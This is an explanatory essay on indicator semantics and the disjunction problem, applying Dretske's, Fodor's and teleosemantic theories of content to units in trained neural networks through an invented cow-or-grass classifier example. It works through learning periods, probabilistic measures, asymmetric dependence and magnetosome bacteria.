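# Indicator semantics and the disjunction problem in artificial neural networks

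## What is the disjunction problem, and how does it arise in a trained network?

Indicator semantics is a family of theories about how a physical state comes to be about something. These theories hold that an internal state represents whatever it reliably indicates, so a pattern of firing in someone's brain represents cows if cows reliably set it off. The disjunction problem is a standard objection that such theories seem unable to account for error. A horse in bad light, for instance, may also set off the pattern, though it should not. If the pattern's causes determine what it represents, then it represents "cow or horse in bad light", and its response to the horse is not an error.

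Philosophers formulated the problem in the 1970s and 1980s while studying minds. It also arises for artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that acquire their internal states through training on examples. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that machine-learning researchers use the word "representation" for any internal encoding a model can work with, usually without an account of what fixes its content. That is often enough for engineering, but anyone who claims that a network's internal state is about cows, and that the network has therefore made a mistake when the state occurs without a cow present, needs such an account.

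### Signs that cannot be false

A *vehicle* is the physical or computational item that carries a content, such as ink on a page, the activation of a nerve cell, or a number in a computer's memory. Its *content* is what it is about, or how things have to be for it to be accurate. A complete description of the ink would not reveal what the words mean, and the same marks could have meant something else. *Misrepresentation* occurs when a vehicle's content does not fit the situation, as when someone thinks there is a cow behind the fence and there is only a horse. In *Information and Content*, a survey of theories in this area, Cohen requires any acceptable theory to allow for misrepresentation. People do get things wrong, so a theory that implies their thoughts are always accurate must be mistaken.

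Much of the meaning in nature leaves no room for error. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, compared the remark that some spots mean measles with the remark that three rings on a bus's bell mean the bus is full. A speaker can make the remark about the bell and then add that the conductor has made a mistake and the bus is not full. But if the patient did not have measles, the spots did not mean measles. Grice called the meaning of the spots *natural* and the meaning of the bell *nonnatural*. The usual example of natural meaning now is smoke in a forest, which naturally means fire only if there is a fire (*Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

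Indication is a theoretical version of natural meaning, and Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defined it very strictly. A signal carries the information that something is F when the probability of its being F is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but would be lower without the signal. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the reading makes this certain. Dretske rejected any lower threshold partly because, at 0.9 for example, every link in a chain of signals could pass the test while the chain as a whole failed it, so information would be lost even though each link carried it. On this definition, false information is not a kind of information, just as, in Dretske's comparison, a decoy duck is not a kind of duck.

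Loosening the definition does not help. In *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, Fodor (1984) observed of such causal theories that correlations can be better or worse, but the idea of a miscorrelation makes no sense. When a theatre's smoke machine produces smoke without fire, the correlation between smoke and fire gets a little weaker, but the smoke is not a false representation of fire.

The main reason to build a theory of content on a relation that has no place for error is that the relation exists whether or not anybody interprets it. Fodor was looking for conditions under which one thing represents another, stated without words like "means" or "refers", since an account that presupposes representation does not explain it. He knew of only two candidates, resemblance and causation, and resemblance fails. It is symmetric, which representation is not, and it cannot single out one object among several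 that look alike. In the encyclopedia's example, a photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, but it is a photograph of Judy because she played a part in producing it.

### From causes to disjunctions

In *Covariance II*, Cummins sets out the simplest causal theory of representation, which Fodor himself called crude. On this theory, an internal state of a certain type represents the property whose instances reliably cause states of that type. Suppose a woman has an internal state, R, that occurs when she looks at cows. One dark night she looks over a fence at a horse, R occurs, and she mistakes the horse for a cow.

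1. R represents whatever reliably causes R.
2. Cows reliably cause R, so cows are part of what R represents.
3. Horses on dark nights also reliably cause R, so they too are part of what R represents.
4. The content of R is therefore "cow or horse on a dark night".
5. The animal behind the fence is a horse on a dark night. R is accurate, and the woman has made no mistake.

Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* explains why the crude theory makes error impossible for any symbol. To apply a symbol falsely is to apply it to something outside its extension (the set of things it is true of), but on the crude theory, anything that can cause the symbol is inside its extension. If a cow that looks like a horse causes the symbol, what seemed to be a false use of a symbol meaning *horse* is a true use of a symbol meaning *cow or horse*.

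Fodor's own version of the problem is based on correlation. Let S be the situation that R supposedly represents, and T another situation that sometimes produces R. R then correlates better with "S or T" than with either alone. If correlation determines content, the best candidate for R's content is "S or T", and occurrences of R caused by T no longer count as errors. The problem is named for this "or" statement, which logicians call a disjunction.

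Cummins gives two replies to the objection that horses do not *reliably* cause R, since most horses, most of the time, do not cause it. First, the cause becomes reliable if the circumstances are described in enough detail (this horse, that distance, no moon), because those circumstances did in fact produce R. Second, some errors are regular. A man who takes every shrew he meets for a mouse is wrong every time, yet shrews reliably cause his "mouse" state. The second reply seems stronger. A defender of the theory could refuse to count a cause as reliable when only a description of one particular evening makes it so, but could not dismiss the shrews in the same way.

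Despite the disjunction problem, Fodor thought that some kind of causal theory was still the best hope for explaining representation. Such a theory needs a way to distinguish the causes that fix a state's content from those that merely trigger the state. Dretske tried to draw this distinction by appealing to a learning period, Fodor to the dependence of some causal laws on others, and defenders of teleosemantics to the state's function.

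The disjunction problem is usually introduced through cases of error, but it can also arise when nobody has a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* mention a person who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. No dog is present and the person has made no mistake, but the question caused the dog state, so the crude theory has to count such questions among the things the state represents. In Boghossian's example, a thought about platypuses leads to a thought about cows, which would give "cow" the content *cow or platypus-thought*. A theory could therefore discount every misidentification, perhaps by setting aside bad light and long distances, and still get the content of ordinary thinking wrong.

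A similar-sounding difficulty, the *distality problem*, arises because a chain of causes lies between the cow and the woman's state R: light coming off the animal, an image on the retina, and signals in the optic nerve. Each of these causes R, and the problem is to explain why R represents the distant cause, the cow, and not one of the nearer ones. The candidates here are the cow and its own effects, whereas in the disjunction problem they are different things in the world, cows and horses. Even a proof that horses form no part of R's content would leave open whether R represents cows or a certain sort of retinal image. Writers often treat the two problems together, as do Landau and Keren and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses the retinal projection of a dog as a test case alongside a fox that looks like a dog. Separating them is useful for networks, as the numbers below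 show.

### Units, weights and small corrections

An artificial neural network is a large calculation made up of many small ones, called *units*. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's *activation*. In a network that classifies pictures, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the final output might be a score for "cow". The units in between are arranged in layers. According to Landau and Keren, early layers may come to detect edges, while later ones become sensitive to parts of objects and larger structures in the scene.

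Programmers choose how the units connect, but they do not write the edge detectors in. The weights start out more or less random and training changes them. For each picture in the *training data* there is a label, here 1 for "cow" and 0 for "no cow". A *loss function* turns the gap between the network's output and the label into a single number, which is larger the worse the output. The training procedure then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

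new weight = old weight − (step size × rate of change of the loss with that weight)

The procedure repeats this many times. Afterwards the weights usually stay fixed, and people run the network on pictures that were not used in training. The distinction between training data and later use is important for what follows, because the new pictures may differ from the old ones in ways nobody planned for.

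A unit's activation is an obvious candidate for a vehicle, but its content is much less obvious. A network trained to recognise cows receives only patterns of pixels and labels of one or zero, and only the people who did the labelling interpret a one as "cow". If some other feature of the pictures correlates with the labels, training can just as well make a unit sensitive to that feature, or to a mixture of features. Landau and Keren illustrate Fodor's problem with a brain state for dogs that a horse in poor light also triggers. They extend the point to machine-learning models, arguing that measuring how a model's activations vary with its inputs cannot by itself determine what an activation represents. They also cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and properties grows with the size of the model, which means that larger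 networks have more accidental candidates for content.

### The cow case

In an invented example, a network trains on 1,000 pictures labelled "cow" or "no cow". One unit in the network pushes the output towards "cow", and it *fires* when its activation passes a fixed threshold. Cows mostly stand on grass, so most of the cow pictures also contain grass. The training data has two versions, a *mixed set* and a *confounded set*.

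| Kind of picture | Mixed set | Trained unit fires on (mixed set) | Confounded set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | 475 | 500 |
| Cow off grass | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| Grass without cow | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| Neither | 475 | 0 | 500 |

In the mixed set, the trained unit fires on 510 pictures: 490 of the 500 with cows, and 20 with grass but no cow. It also fires on 495 of the 500 pictures with grass, so it looks more like a grass detector than a cow detector. Here are four things its firing might represent, with a score for each. A picture counts as a match if the unit fires when the candidate is present or doesn't fire when it is absent.

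| Candidate content | Firings that would be true | Firings that would be false | Pictures that match, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 490 | 20 | 970 |
| Grass | 495 | 15 | 980 |
| Cow on grass | 475 | 35 | 965 |
| Cow or grass | 510 | 0 | 985 |

The disjunction fits best, just as in Fodor's argument. It also meets Dretske's standard, at least if frequencies in the set can stand in for probabilities. Given that the unit fires, "cow or grass" is certain, while "cow" has a probability of about 0.96 and "grass" about 0.97. This result is partly guaranteed, because adding alternatives to an "or" statement can never lower its probability. The column of matches is harder to dismiss, because there a candidate loses points whenever it is present and the unit stays silent. "Cow or grass" loses 15 points that way and still has the highest score.

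A more detailed description can also cover those 15 pictures. Suppose that the ten cows and five meadows for which the unit did not fire were all in fog. Then "cow or grass, in clear air" matches all 1,000 pictures. Cummins's remark about describing the case in enough detail applies both when the unit fires and when it does not, and a person with enough patience could find a description that fits any pattern of responses.

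All 25 pictures of grass without a cow were labelled 0, and the loss function penalised any output that leaned towards "cow". Such an output is therefore wrong by the labellers' standard. But whether the unit's own firing is false depends on what the firing represents, which the labels don't establish without further argument.

In the confounded set, even the small differences in the table disappear, because every picture with a cow has grass and every picture with grass has a cow. A unit that fires on all 500 of those pictures and on none of the others matches "cow" on all 1,000 pictures. It matches "grass", "cow on grass" and "cow or grass" equally well. The labels can't settle which is right, because labels for "grass" would be identical to labels for "cow". Dretske discusses a similar case in which all the spheres around happen to be plastic. He argues that a nerve cell's state can depend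 on a thing's being spherical without depending on its being plastic, provided the link between the two properties is an accident. The same may be true of cows and grass, but no count over the confounded set can show which of them the unit depends on. Finding out requires testing the unit on a picture of a cow on a beach or an empty meadow.

The distality problem also arises here, and in one respect it is worse. Once the weights are fixed, the pixels completely determine the unit's activation. For either training set, there is an enormous but definite set of pixel patterns on which the unit fires, and it will fire on exactly those patterns in future pictures too. Nothing in the field, whether cows or grass, can correlate with the unit's firing as reliably. If the unit represents cows or grass rather than pixel patterns, something other than the strength of the correlation must make it so.

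What the unit represents determines whether the network's output counts as a mistake. Suppose that, after training on the confounded set, the unit fires at a picture of an empty meadow and the network outputs "cow". If the unit represents cows, it has misrepresented the meadow, and the output repeats the error. If it represents grass, or cow-or-grass, it was accurate, and people were wrong to treat it as a cow detector.

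## Can indication fix content without an appeal to function?

### The learning period

Dretske's demand for certainty is a little easier to meet than it sounds, because what the receiver already knows counts too. If a chess player already knows that her opponent's knight is on one of two squares, learning that it is not on the first gives her the information that it is on the second. In the mixed set of the cow case, the unit also fires on 20 empty meadows, so its firing does not carry the information that there is a cow. It would carry that information for a receiver who already knew that the picture was not of an empty meadow.

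Since information cannot be false, Dretske needed something else to explain how beliefs can be. In his 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, he turned to learning. He compared internal states with the symbols on a map. Blue ink means water because map-makers use it to carry information about water, and it keeps that meaning even when someone draws a lake in the wrong place. Nobody assigns such a role to a nerve cell, but Dretske thought that learning could give it one. An adult shows a child birds and other animals, correcting her until she can tell which are birds. By then, something in her head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered a state that developed to carry information about birds, so her belief is false.

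The proposal transfers easily to a network, with pictures as the lessons and labels as the corrections. It also avoids one of Fodor's objections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor complained that no principled line separates learning a concept from having learned it, since children mix correct and incorrect uses of a word for a long time. A network's learning period ends with the last change to its weights, and engineers can look up when that was. If they resume training later, a second period begins.

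The cow case fits the proposal less well. The unit was still firing on 20 empty meadows when training on the mixed set ended, so during the learning period it never carried the information that a cow was present. Training on the confounded set has the opposite result, since the unit's firing then correlates perfectly with both cows and grass.

Dretske discussed a similar difficulty about water. All water contains oxygen atoms, as a matter of law, so every lesson about water is also a lesson about oxygen. He replied that one can test the child on rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. If she doesn't respond to them, then oxygen was not the property that caused her responses during the lessons. A cow on a beach would be the equivalent test for the confounded set. But this reply identifies what a state represents with whatever causes it. By that standard, the child who says "bird"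 to an aeroplane has a state that represents birds or aeroplanes, so she has made no mistake.

Fodor's main objection to the learning period relies on a counterfactual. Suppose a pupil finishes her lessons in recognising dogs and immediately takes a fox for a dog. If the fox had turned up during her last lesson, it would have set off the same state. We could equally say, then, that she learned "dog or fox", in which case her thought about the fox is true. The theory can't appeal to the teacher's intention to teach her "dog", because the content of her state would then depend on the content of the teacher's intentions, and content is what the theory was supposed to explain.

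Fodor's claim about what would have happened during training is easy to test on a network if someone has saved a copy of the weights from the end of training. One loads the copy, shows it a horse in bad light, and sees whether the unit fires, without changing any weights. The equivalent test is impossible with a child, because nobody can take her back to her last lesson and show her a fox. For the network, however, the result is known in advance. The weights don't change after training ends, so anything that sets off the unit now would have set it off then.

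A defender of the learning period could ask what would have happened if the training set had included pictures of horses labelled 0. The loss function would have penalised the output "cow", and the weights would have changed. This too can be tested, by adding such pictures and retraining from the same starting weights. If the new unit ignores horses, then in some sense the original training was aimed at excluding them.

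However, the result depends on the labels. Adding empty meadows to the confounded set with the label 0 will push the unit towards cows, while adding them with the label 1 will push it towards grass. Which label the pictures would get depends on what the labellers understand by "cow", so the account depends on the teacher's intentions again. The defender has a better case with the 25 empty meadows in the mixed set, because their labels exist as zeros in a file, and training responded to those zeros regardless of what anyone meant by them. But whether a penalty can help to give a state its content is a question about functions, and knowing what the state indicated does not answer it. *Naturalizing Semantics*, a 1990 dissertation, also concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to make misrepresentation possible.

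Jesse Prinz later relied on a single moment of learning. *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content* (Artiga 2012) describes his theory as saying that a concept refers to the things that reliably cause it, in the actual world and in similar possible worlds, if one of those things was also its first cause. Artiga imagines someone who forms a concept on seeing a caiman and then applies it to crocodiles for the rest of his life. The theory implies that he is wrong about every crocodile, unless a new concept replaced the old one at some definite moment. This objection is even stronger for networks. A unit with random starting weights may first fire at a picture of a boat. Training then changes the unit in very small steps, so it is hard to see which step could start a new concept.

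### The strongest statistical link

Other theories drop the demand for certainty. On these theories, a state represents whatever it has the strongest statistical link with, and it misrepresents when something with a weaker link triggers it. Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, proposed that the content of neural responses depends on the causes with which they have the highest statistical dependence across all conditions. One of his examples is H1, a nerve cell in the blowfly whose firing depends above all on horizontal movement across the visual field. A quick succession of flashes can create the illusion of movement and make H1 fire. H1 misrepresents in this case because it still represents movement, the cause on which its firing depends most across all conditions.

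The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory, which covers only mental terms for natural kinds, such as animal species. On this theory, a term refers to the kind whose members trigger it in the largest share of encounters. If a creature meets six cats and three ferrets, and four of the cats and all of the ferrets trigger a term, the term refers to ferrets, even though more cats than ferrets trigger it.

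Marius Usher and Eliasmith both measured the link by *mutual information*, which is roughly how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The table gives three measures for the mixed set. Its last row is for the large set of all pixel patterns on which the unit fires.

| Candidate content | Probability of the candidate, given firing | Probability of firing, given the candidate | Mutual information (bits) |
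|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 0.961 | 0.980 | 0.81 |
| Grass | 0.971 | 0.990 | 0.86 |
| Cow on grass | 0.931 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Cow or grass | 1 | 0.971 | 0.90 |
| Firing pixel patterns | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

"Cow" does not come first in any column. If we set the pixel patterns aside for now, "cow or grass" has the highest probability given firing and the highest mutual information. Rupert's theory uses the middle column, where "cow on grass" comes first. But neither "cow or grass" nor "cow on grass" is a natural kind, so on his theory the unit represents grass, assuming grass is a natural kind.

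This is not yet an objection to the theories, because the invented unit may really be a grass detector. What is more worrying is that the answer depends so heavily on the measure. Even the term "mutual information" covers two quantities, as Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, point out. The table shows the quantity usual in information theory, which is an average over all the combinations of firing or not firing with the candidate's presence or absence. Usher and Eliasmith framed their theories in terms of a simpler quantity, the logarithm of

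P(unit fires | candidate) / P(unit fires)

where P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. Since the denominator is the same for every candidate, this quantity always ranks them in the same order as the middle column. On one reading of "mutual information" the unit represents cow-or-grass, and on the other it represents cow-on-grass.

The probabilities also depend on which pictures one counts. Imagine a new collection with 400 cows on grass, 100 cows off grass, 20 empty meadows and 480 pictures of neither. Suppose the unit responds to each kind of picture at the same rate as before, so that it fires on 400, 60, 16 and 0 of them. Given that the unit fires, the probability of a cow is now 0.966 and the probability of grass is 0.874. A cow is now more probable than grass, although the weights have not changed. Eliasmith's phrase "under all stimulus conditions" is meant to prevent this, but it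 requires a list of all the pictures the network could receive, with a probability for each, and neither the network nor its training data supplies such a list.

The bottom row of the table illustrates the distality problem. Firing pixel patterns are first, or tied for first, on every measure. Eliasmith considers a similar problem for a neural "dog" state, which might represent the light particles that travel from the dog to the eye instead of the dog. The state doesn't depend much on any particular particle, but one could define a more suitable set, such as all the particles that have ever bounced off the dog and are about to reach the retina. He gives three reasons for choosing the dog anyway: it is much simpler to specify than the set, people also hear, smell and touch dogs, and the state leads people to ascribe properties such as viciousness, which make sense for dogs but not for particles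 of light.

These reasons are less convincing for a picture classifier, which has no other senses. The dog is simpler than the particles because all the particles came from it, but 20 of the 510 firing patterns in the mixed set came from meadows without cows, so "cow" is not a simpler description of the same set. Eliasmith's point about viciousness could still apply to a network that did something suitable with the unit's output. But that point concerns what the rest of the system does with the state, so it relies on more than the statistical link between the state and its causes.

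### Testing the probabilistic theories together

A better measure might solve both problems. Roche and Sober examined a large family of theories on which a state's content depends only on its possible causes and their probabilities. They began with eight theories, two of which turned out to be equivalent.

| The state represents X if and only if... | Disjunction problem | Distality problem |
|---|---|---|
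| X is certain, given the state | Fails | Fails |
| The state is certain, given X | Passes | Fails |
| X and the state make each other more probable (two equivalent theories) | Passes | Fails |
| X is more probable than any rival, given the state | Fails | Passes |
| The state is more probable given X than given any rival | Passes | Fails |
| The state raises the probability of X more than that of any rival | Passes | Fails |
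| X raises the probability of the state more than any rival does | Passes | Fails |

The standard was very low, since a theory passes if it selects the right content on at least one possible assignment of probabilities, however unrealistic. Roche and Sober therefore regard a pass as a minor victory, but a theory that fails does not select the right content on any assignment.

Two theories fail on disjunction because, if Y sometimes occurs with the state but never together with X, then given the state, X is not certain and "X or Y" is more probable than X. The theories that pass can do so because adding an alternative to the content may lower the probability of the state given that content. In one of Roche and Sober's examples, the state is certain given X, but has a probability of only 0.149 given Y and 0.330 given "X or Y".

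This also corrects Fodor's argument that a state always correlates better with the disjunction. The argument works if "correlation" means the probability of a cause given the state, but not if it means Pearson's correlation coefficient, the usual statistical measure, because adding an alternative can lower that coefficient. In the cow case, the disjunction does correlate best, with coefficients of 0.94 for cow, 0.96 for grass and 0.97 for cow or grass.

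Distality is harder because each link in a causal chain can lose something. Let B be the occurrence of the state, X a distant cause and C a nearer cause through which X acts. Roche and Sober assume that once C is settled, X makes no further difference to B. It follows that

P(B | X) − P(B) = [P(B | C) − P(B)] × [P(C | X) − P(C)] / [1 − P(C)]

The last fraction is below 1 unless X guarantees C, so the distant cause raises the probability of the state less than the nearer cause does. In the mixed set, let X be a cow, C a pixel pattern that makes the unit fire, and B the firing of the unit. The fraction is (0.98 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.96. A cow raises the probability of firing by 0.47, and such a pattern raises it by 0.49.

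The theory that a state represents whatever is most probable given that state passes the distality test, but it favours the distant cause only if the state sometimes occurs without the nearer one. That cannot happen in a network with fixed weights if the nearer cause is the whole set of firing patterns. A reviewer of Roche and Sober's paper suggested, in effect, considering the patterns singly. If the 510 pictures all differ, each pattern has a probability of about 0.002 given that the unit fires, far below the 0.961 for cow. But the disjunction of the patterns still has a probability of 1, and the theory also fails on disjunction.

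Roche and Sober next combined the theories into 240 hybrids. Half require two or more of the conditions at once, and half require at least one of two or more. None of the hybrids solved both problems, and neither did further theories based on Pearson's coefficient and on average mutual information. One theory that did pass both tests compares the square of X's probability given the state with the square of X's probability beforehand. Roche and Sober don't recommend it, since there is no obvious reason to square the probabilities rather than cube them. It also fails a stricter disjunction test, in which both X and Y make the state more probable. The cow case is an example, and this theory, too, selects "cow or grass" there.

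The disjunction test assumes that X and Y never occur together, but cows and grass do. We can meet the assumption by comparing "cow" with "grass without a cow". The probability of firing is then 0.98 given a cow, 0.80 given grass without a cow, and 0.971 given either, so "cow" ranks first. But we can just as well compare "grass" with "cow without grass". The probabilities are then 0.99, 0.60 and 0.971, so "grass" ranks first. A theory that uses this measure therefore gives whichever answer we built into the list of candidates.

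Roche and Sober leave open the possibility that a probabilistic theory could succeed. They point out that many such theories remain unexamined, and that a theory can combine probabilities with something else. A theory of content for a network with fixed weights seems to need that addition, because no cause in the field can score higher than the firing patterns on any of these measures.

### When networks agree with each other

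The same limits apply to comparisons between networks. Huh and colleagues (2024) found that as models become larger and more capable, their internal states become more alike, even between models trained on different types of data. They proposed that the models converge because they all increasingly approximate one underlying reality, and called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Landau and Keren use the disjunction problem to argue that the evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion.

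The evidence comes from a measure called kernel alignment. For each pair of inputs, researchers calculate how similar the network's internal states are, and this grid of numbers is the network's *kernel*. Two networks align if their kernels are similar, meaning that inputs close together for one network are also close together for the other. Landau and Keren object that the measure shows only that two networks organise their inputs in similar ways, not what their states represent.

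For example, suppose two networks each have a unit that, on the confounded set, has an activation of 1 for the 500 pictures of cows on grass and 0 for the rest. If the similarity of two pictures is the product of their activations, the two kernels are identical, so the units align perfectly. But one unit may depend on the shape of the animal and the other on the texture of the field, in which case a cow on a beach would activate only the first.

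Supporters of the hypothesis could reply that very large training sets include cows on beaches, so larger models have fewer such coincidences to exploit. That seems right, and it may explain some real convergence. But it would not help with causes that occur together in every picture, such as a cow and the pattern of pixels it produces. Landau and Keren themselves accept a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

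Landau and Keren also rely on the finding by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that chance correlations become more numerous as models grow. They write that many of the reported alignment effects disappeared once Gröger and colleagues controlled for these correlations. Some local, task-relevant similarity remained, and Gröger and colleagues named their more modest view "Aristotelian".

Landau and Keren take this as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences, but chance correlation is a different problem. It is a weakness in the evidence, which a better statistical control can remove. The disjunction problem arises even when the correlation is genuine. Horses do set off the cow state in bad light, and the unit in the mixed set does fire at meadows. Even if Gröger and colleagues had found that all the alignment survived their controls, that would not have settled what the aligned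 states represent.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution uses neither a learning period nor probabilities. It starts from the thought that errors depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses don't depend on errors. A fox sets off someone's dog state because she mistakes it for a dog, and it could not do so if dogs did not set off the state. If she learned to recognise foxes, dogs would go on setting it off as before. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of this theory of *asymmetric dependence*, a state R represents X if:

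1. It is a law that Xs cause R.
2. If anything other than an X actually causes R, it does so only because Xs cause R, and Xs do not cause R because of it.
3. The dependence holds at a time. If the link between X and R were to break, the other links would break at the same instant.

Dogs-or-foxes don't meet these conditions, because the link from dogs-or-foxes to R depends on the link from dogs. Fodor uses the third condition to answer a counterexample. Food makes a dog salivate, and after training with a bell, the bell does too. The bell has this effect only because food did, yet salivation isn't a thought about food that could be false. Fodor replies that this dependence is historical, while his theory concerns dependence in the present. He also offered his conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so a state that doesn't meet them might get its content in some other way.

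In the cow case, the theory's answer depends on whether the unit would stop firing at grass if cows could no longer activate it, and whether it would keep firing at cows if grass could no longer activate it. These are better questions than how often the unit fires at each. Researchers can try to answer them by experimenting on a network, but they first have to decide what counts as breaking the link between the unit and cows or grass.

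Breaking the link between cows and the unit might mean *ablation*, which is the removal of part of a network, for example by setting some weights to zero. Suppose a picture can make the unit fire through either of two routes, one sensitive to outlines and the other to textures. Cows use both routes, and grass uses only the texture route. If an engineer stops cows from setting off the unit by removing the final connection in each route, grass stops setting it off too. If she removes only the final connection in the texture route, grass stops setting it off but cows still do. By this test, the dependence is asymmetric and the unit represents cows. But she could also stop cows from setting off the unit by removing earlier connections that carry signals from cow outlines and cow hide but not from grass. The unit would then still fire at grass, so grass would not depend on cows. The two ways of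 breaking the cow link give different verdicts on the same network with the same weights.

Breaking the link might instead mean retraining the network without it. For the mixed set, this needs no new labels. Without the cow pictures, all the remaining pictures, including the 25 empty meadows, are labelled 0, so nothing would train the unit to fire at grass. Without the grass pictures, there are still 25 cows labelled 1, from which the network could learn something about cows, though probably not as well. So the response to grass depends on the cows in the training set, but the response to cows does not depend on the grass. For the confounded set, leaving out the cows removes the same pictures as leaving out the grass, so retraining cannot determine which response depends on the other.

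The result for the mixed set is probably the one most people would want, but the dependence involved is of the same kind as the bell's dependence on the food. It concerns how the unit came to respond to grass, and Fodor's third condition excludes it. In the trained network, the response to grass may persist without the response to cows.

The link can also be broken by changing the cows instead of the network. If all cows came to look different, they might no longer set off the unit, but the old pixel patterns still would. If someone stopped the patterns from setting off the unit, cows could not set it off either. The link from cows therefore depends on the link from pixel patterns and not the reverse, so by Fodor's conditions the unit represents pixel patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection about dogs and a single retinal image of a dog. It then considers a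 more realistic case, in which dogs set off a mental state through many different images and sounds. No single image is fundamental here, because dogs can still set off the state by other means. But dogs are not fundamental either, so perhaps nothing meets the conditions. A network that accepts pictures of a fixed size, with a fixed number of brightness levels, has finitely many possible inputs. This makes it easier than in an animal's case to treat all the patterns that set off the unit as one cause, which strengthens the objection.

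Causes that the system cannot tell apart raise a different difficulty. People once took two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, for a single substance, jade. At that time, if either mineral had stopped triggering someone's jade state, the other would have stopped too. The dependence was symmetric, so on Fodor's conditions the state represented neither mineral. The same problem arises for a network when a photograph of a model cow matches a photograph of a real cow pixel for pixel.

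Some causes also bypass the senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Adams and Aizawa that a microelectrode could trigger a brain state whether or not dogs could. Engineers can similarly overwrite a unit's activation with any number. Fodor's second condition covers only things that *actually* cause R, so the objection does not apply to a network that nobody has interfered with. But it would be strange if a state that represented cows stopped doing so the first time an engineer overwrote it.

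The most general complaint is that the theory may be circular. According to the theory, foxes set off the dog state only because dogs do. The natural explanation for this dependence is that the state means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs, but that explanation is unavailable because the dependence is supposed to explain the meaning. Artiga makes the same objection to Fodor and Prinz, and *Naturalizing Semantics* identifies a similar circularity in Fodor's notion of applying a symbol.

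The complaint has less force against networks than against brains. In a network, the connections and the training record can explain why one response depends on another without mentioning meaning. For the cow unit, though, the connections yield different answers depending on where one cuts them. The training record does distinguish cows from grass, at least in the mixed set, but it describes the unit's past, and in Fodor's theory only the unit's present counts.

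## How do teleological theories answer the problem, and what do they leave open?

### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Most teleological theories of content rely on an account in which an item's *selected-effects function* is the past effect that explains, through selection, why the item is there now. Animals have hearts today because ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive, breed and pass hearts on to their offspring. The noise did not help any animal survive.

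An item can have such a function and fail to perform it. For example, a damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete the hormone melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because people have pineal glands as a result of what earlier glands did, which was to secrete melatonin (*Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004). Failure can even be the usual outcome. Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics* that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, although fertilisation is their function. Saying that an item is "supposed to" do something therefore only describes its history and does not imply that anyone intended it.

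*Teleosemantics* is the family of theories on which content depends on functions of this kind. It answers the disjunction problem by separating what a state responds to from what it is supposed to respond to. The woman's state R occurs when she sees cows and also when she sees a horse on a dark night. Suppose she has R because states of its type usefully indicated cows in the past. R's function is then to indicate cows. When a horse sets it off, R fails to perform its function, just as the damaged gland does, and this failure is the misrepresentation. R's content is not "cow or horse on a dark night", because responding to horses does not help explain why she has R.

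The teleological reply would apply to a network if training gave its units functions. Effects that lowered the loss would then play the role that effects that helped an animal survive play in the biological case. Showing that training can do this would take a separate argument. Even if it can, a function may not be specific enough to determine what a state represents, as Dretske found when he first tried to use functions this way.

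### Bacteria and a bar magnet

In 1986, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He applied the idea to ocean bacteria that cannot live in oxygen. Their tiny internal magnets, called magnetosomes, pull them towards magnetic north, which normally leads them down to the low-oxygen sediment on the sea floor. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria follow it upwards and die.

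This looks like a natural error in a creature far too simple to have beliefs, but whether it is one depends on the function of the magnetosomes. If their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, they misrepresented where it was. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they did so correctly, since the bar magnet really did change the field. The magnetosomes indicated the sediment only by indicating the field, so any selection for the first was also selection for the second.

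The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this mainly as a form of the distality problem, because the field is a nearer cause of the bacteria's movements than the sediment is. Adding a second sense would not solve the problem. Dretske noticed that if the bacteria could also detect the sediment by its darkness, their state might have the function of indicating "local magnetic north or reduced light".

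His solution was to require learning. If a creature can keep learning new signs of the same distant thing, no single list of nearer causes triggers its inner state throughout its life, so the state cannot have the function of indicating such a list. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, illustrates the argument with an imaginary frog that snaps at flying specks. After swallowing some pellets from a BB gun, the frog learns not to snap when it has just heard the gun's pop. If its inner state represented specks, the frog would now be missing specks that it used to represent correctly, even though it had become better at feeding itself. It seems more natural to say that the state represented flies, or edible things, all along. But Bergman acknowledges Peter Schulte's suggestion that the content of the state may change each time its triggers do.

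Training also changes what triggers a network's units, usually with every step. No single set of pixel patterns activated the cow unit throughout training, so Dretske's argument gives some support to a more distant content. However, the patterns that activate the unit become fixed when training ends, and Schulte's alternative then implies that the unit represents whatever those patterns are. Dretske's argument also doesn't help to choose between cows and grass in the confounded set.

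Requiring learning is also a problem in the case of animals, because it implies that their innate perceptual systems cannot misrepresent anything. Dretske later seems to have dropped the requirement as a general condition on content.

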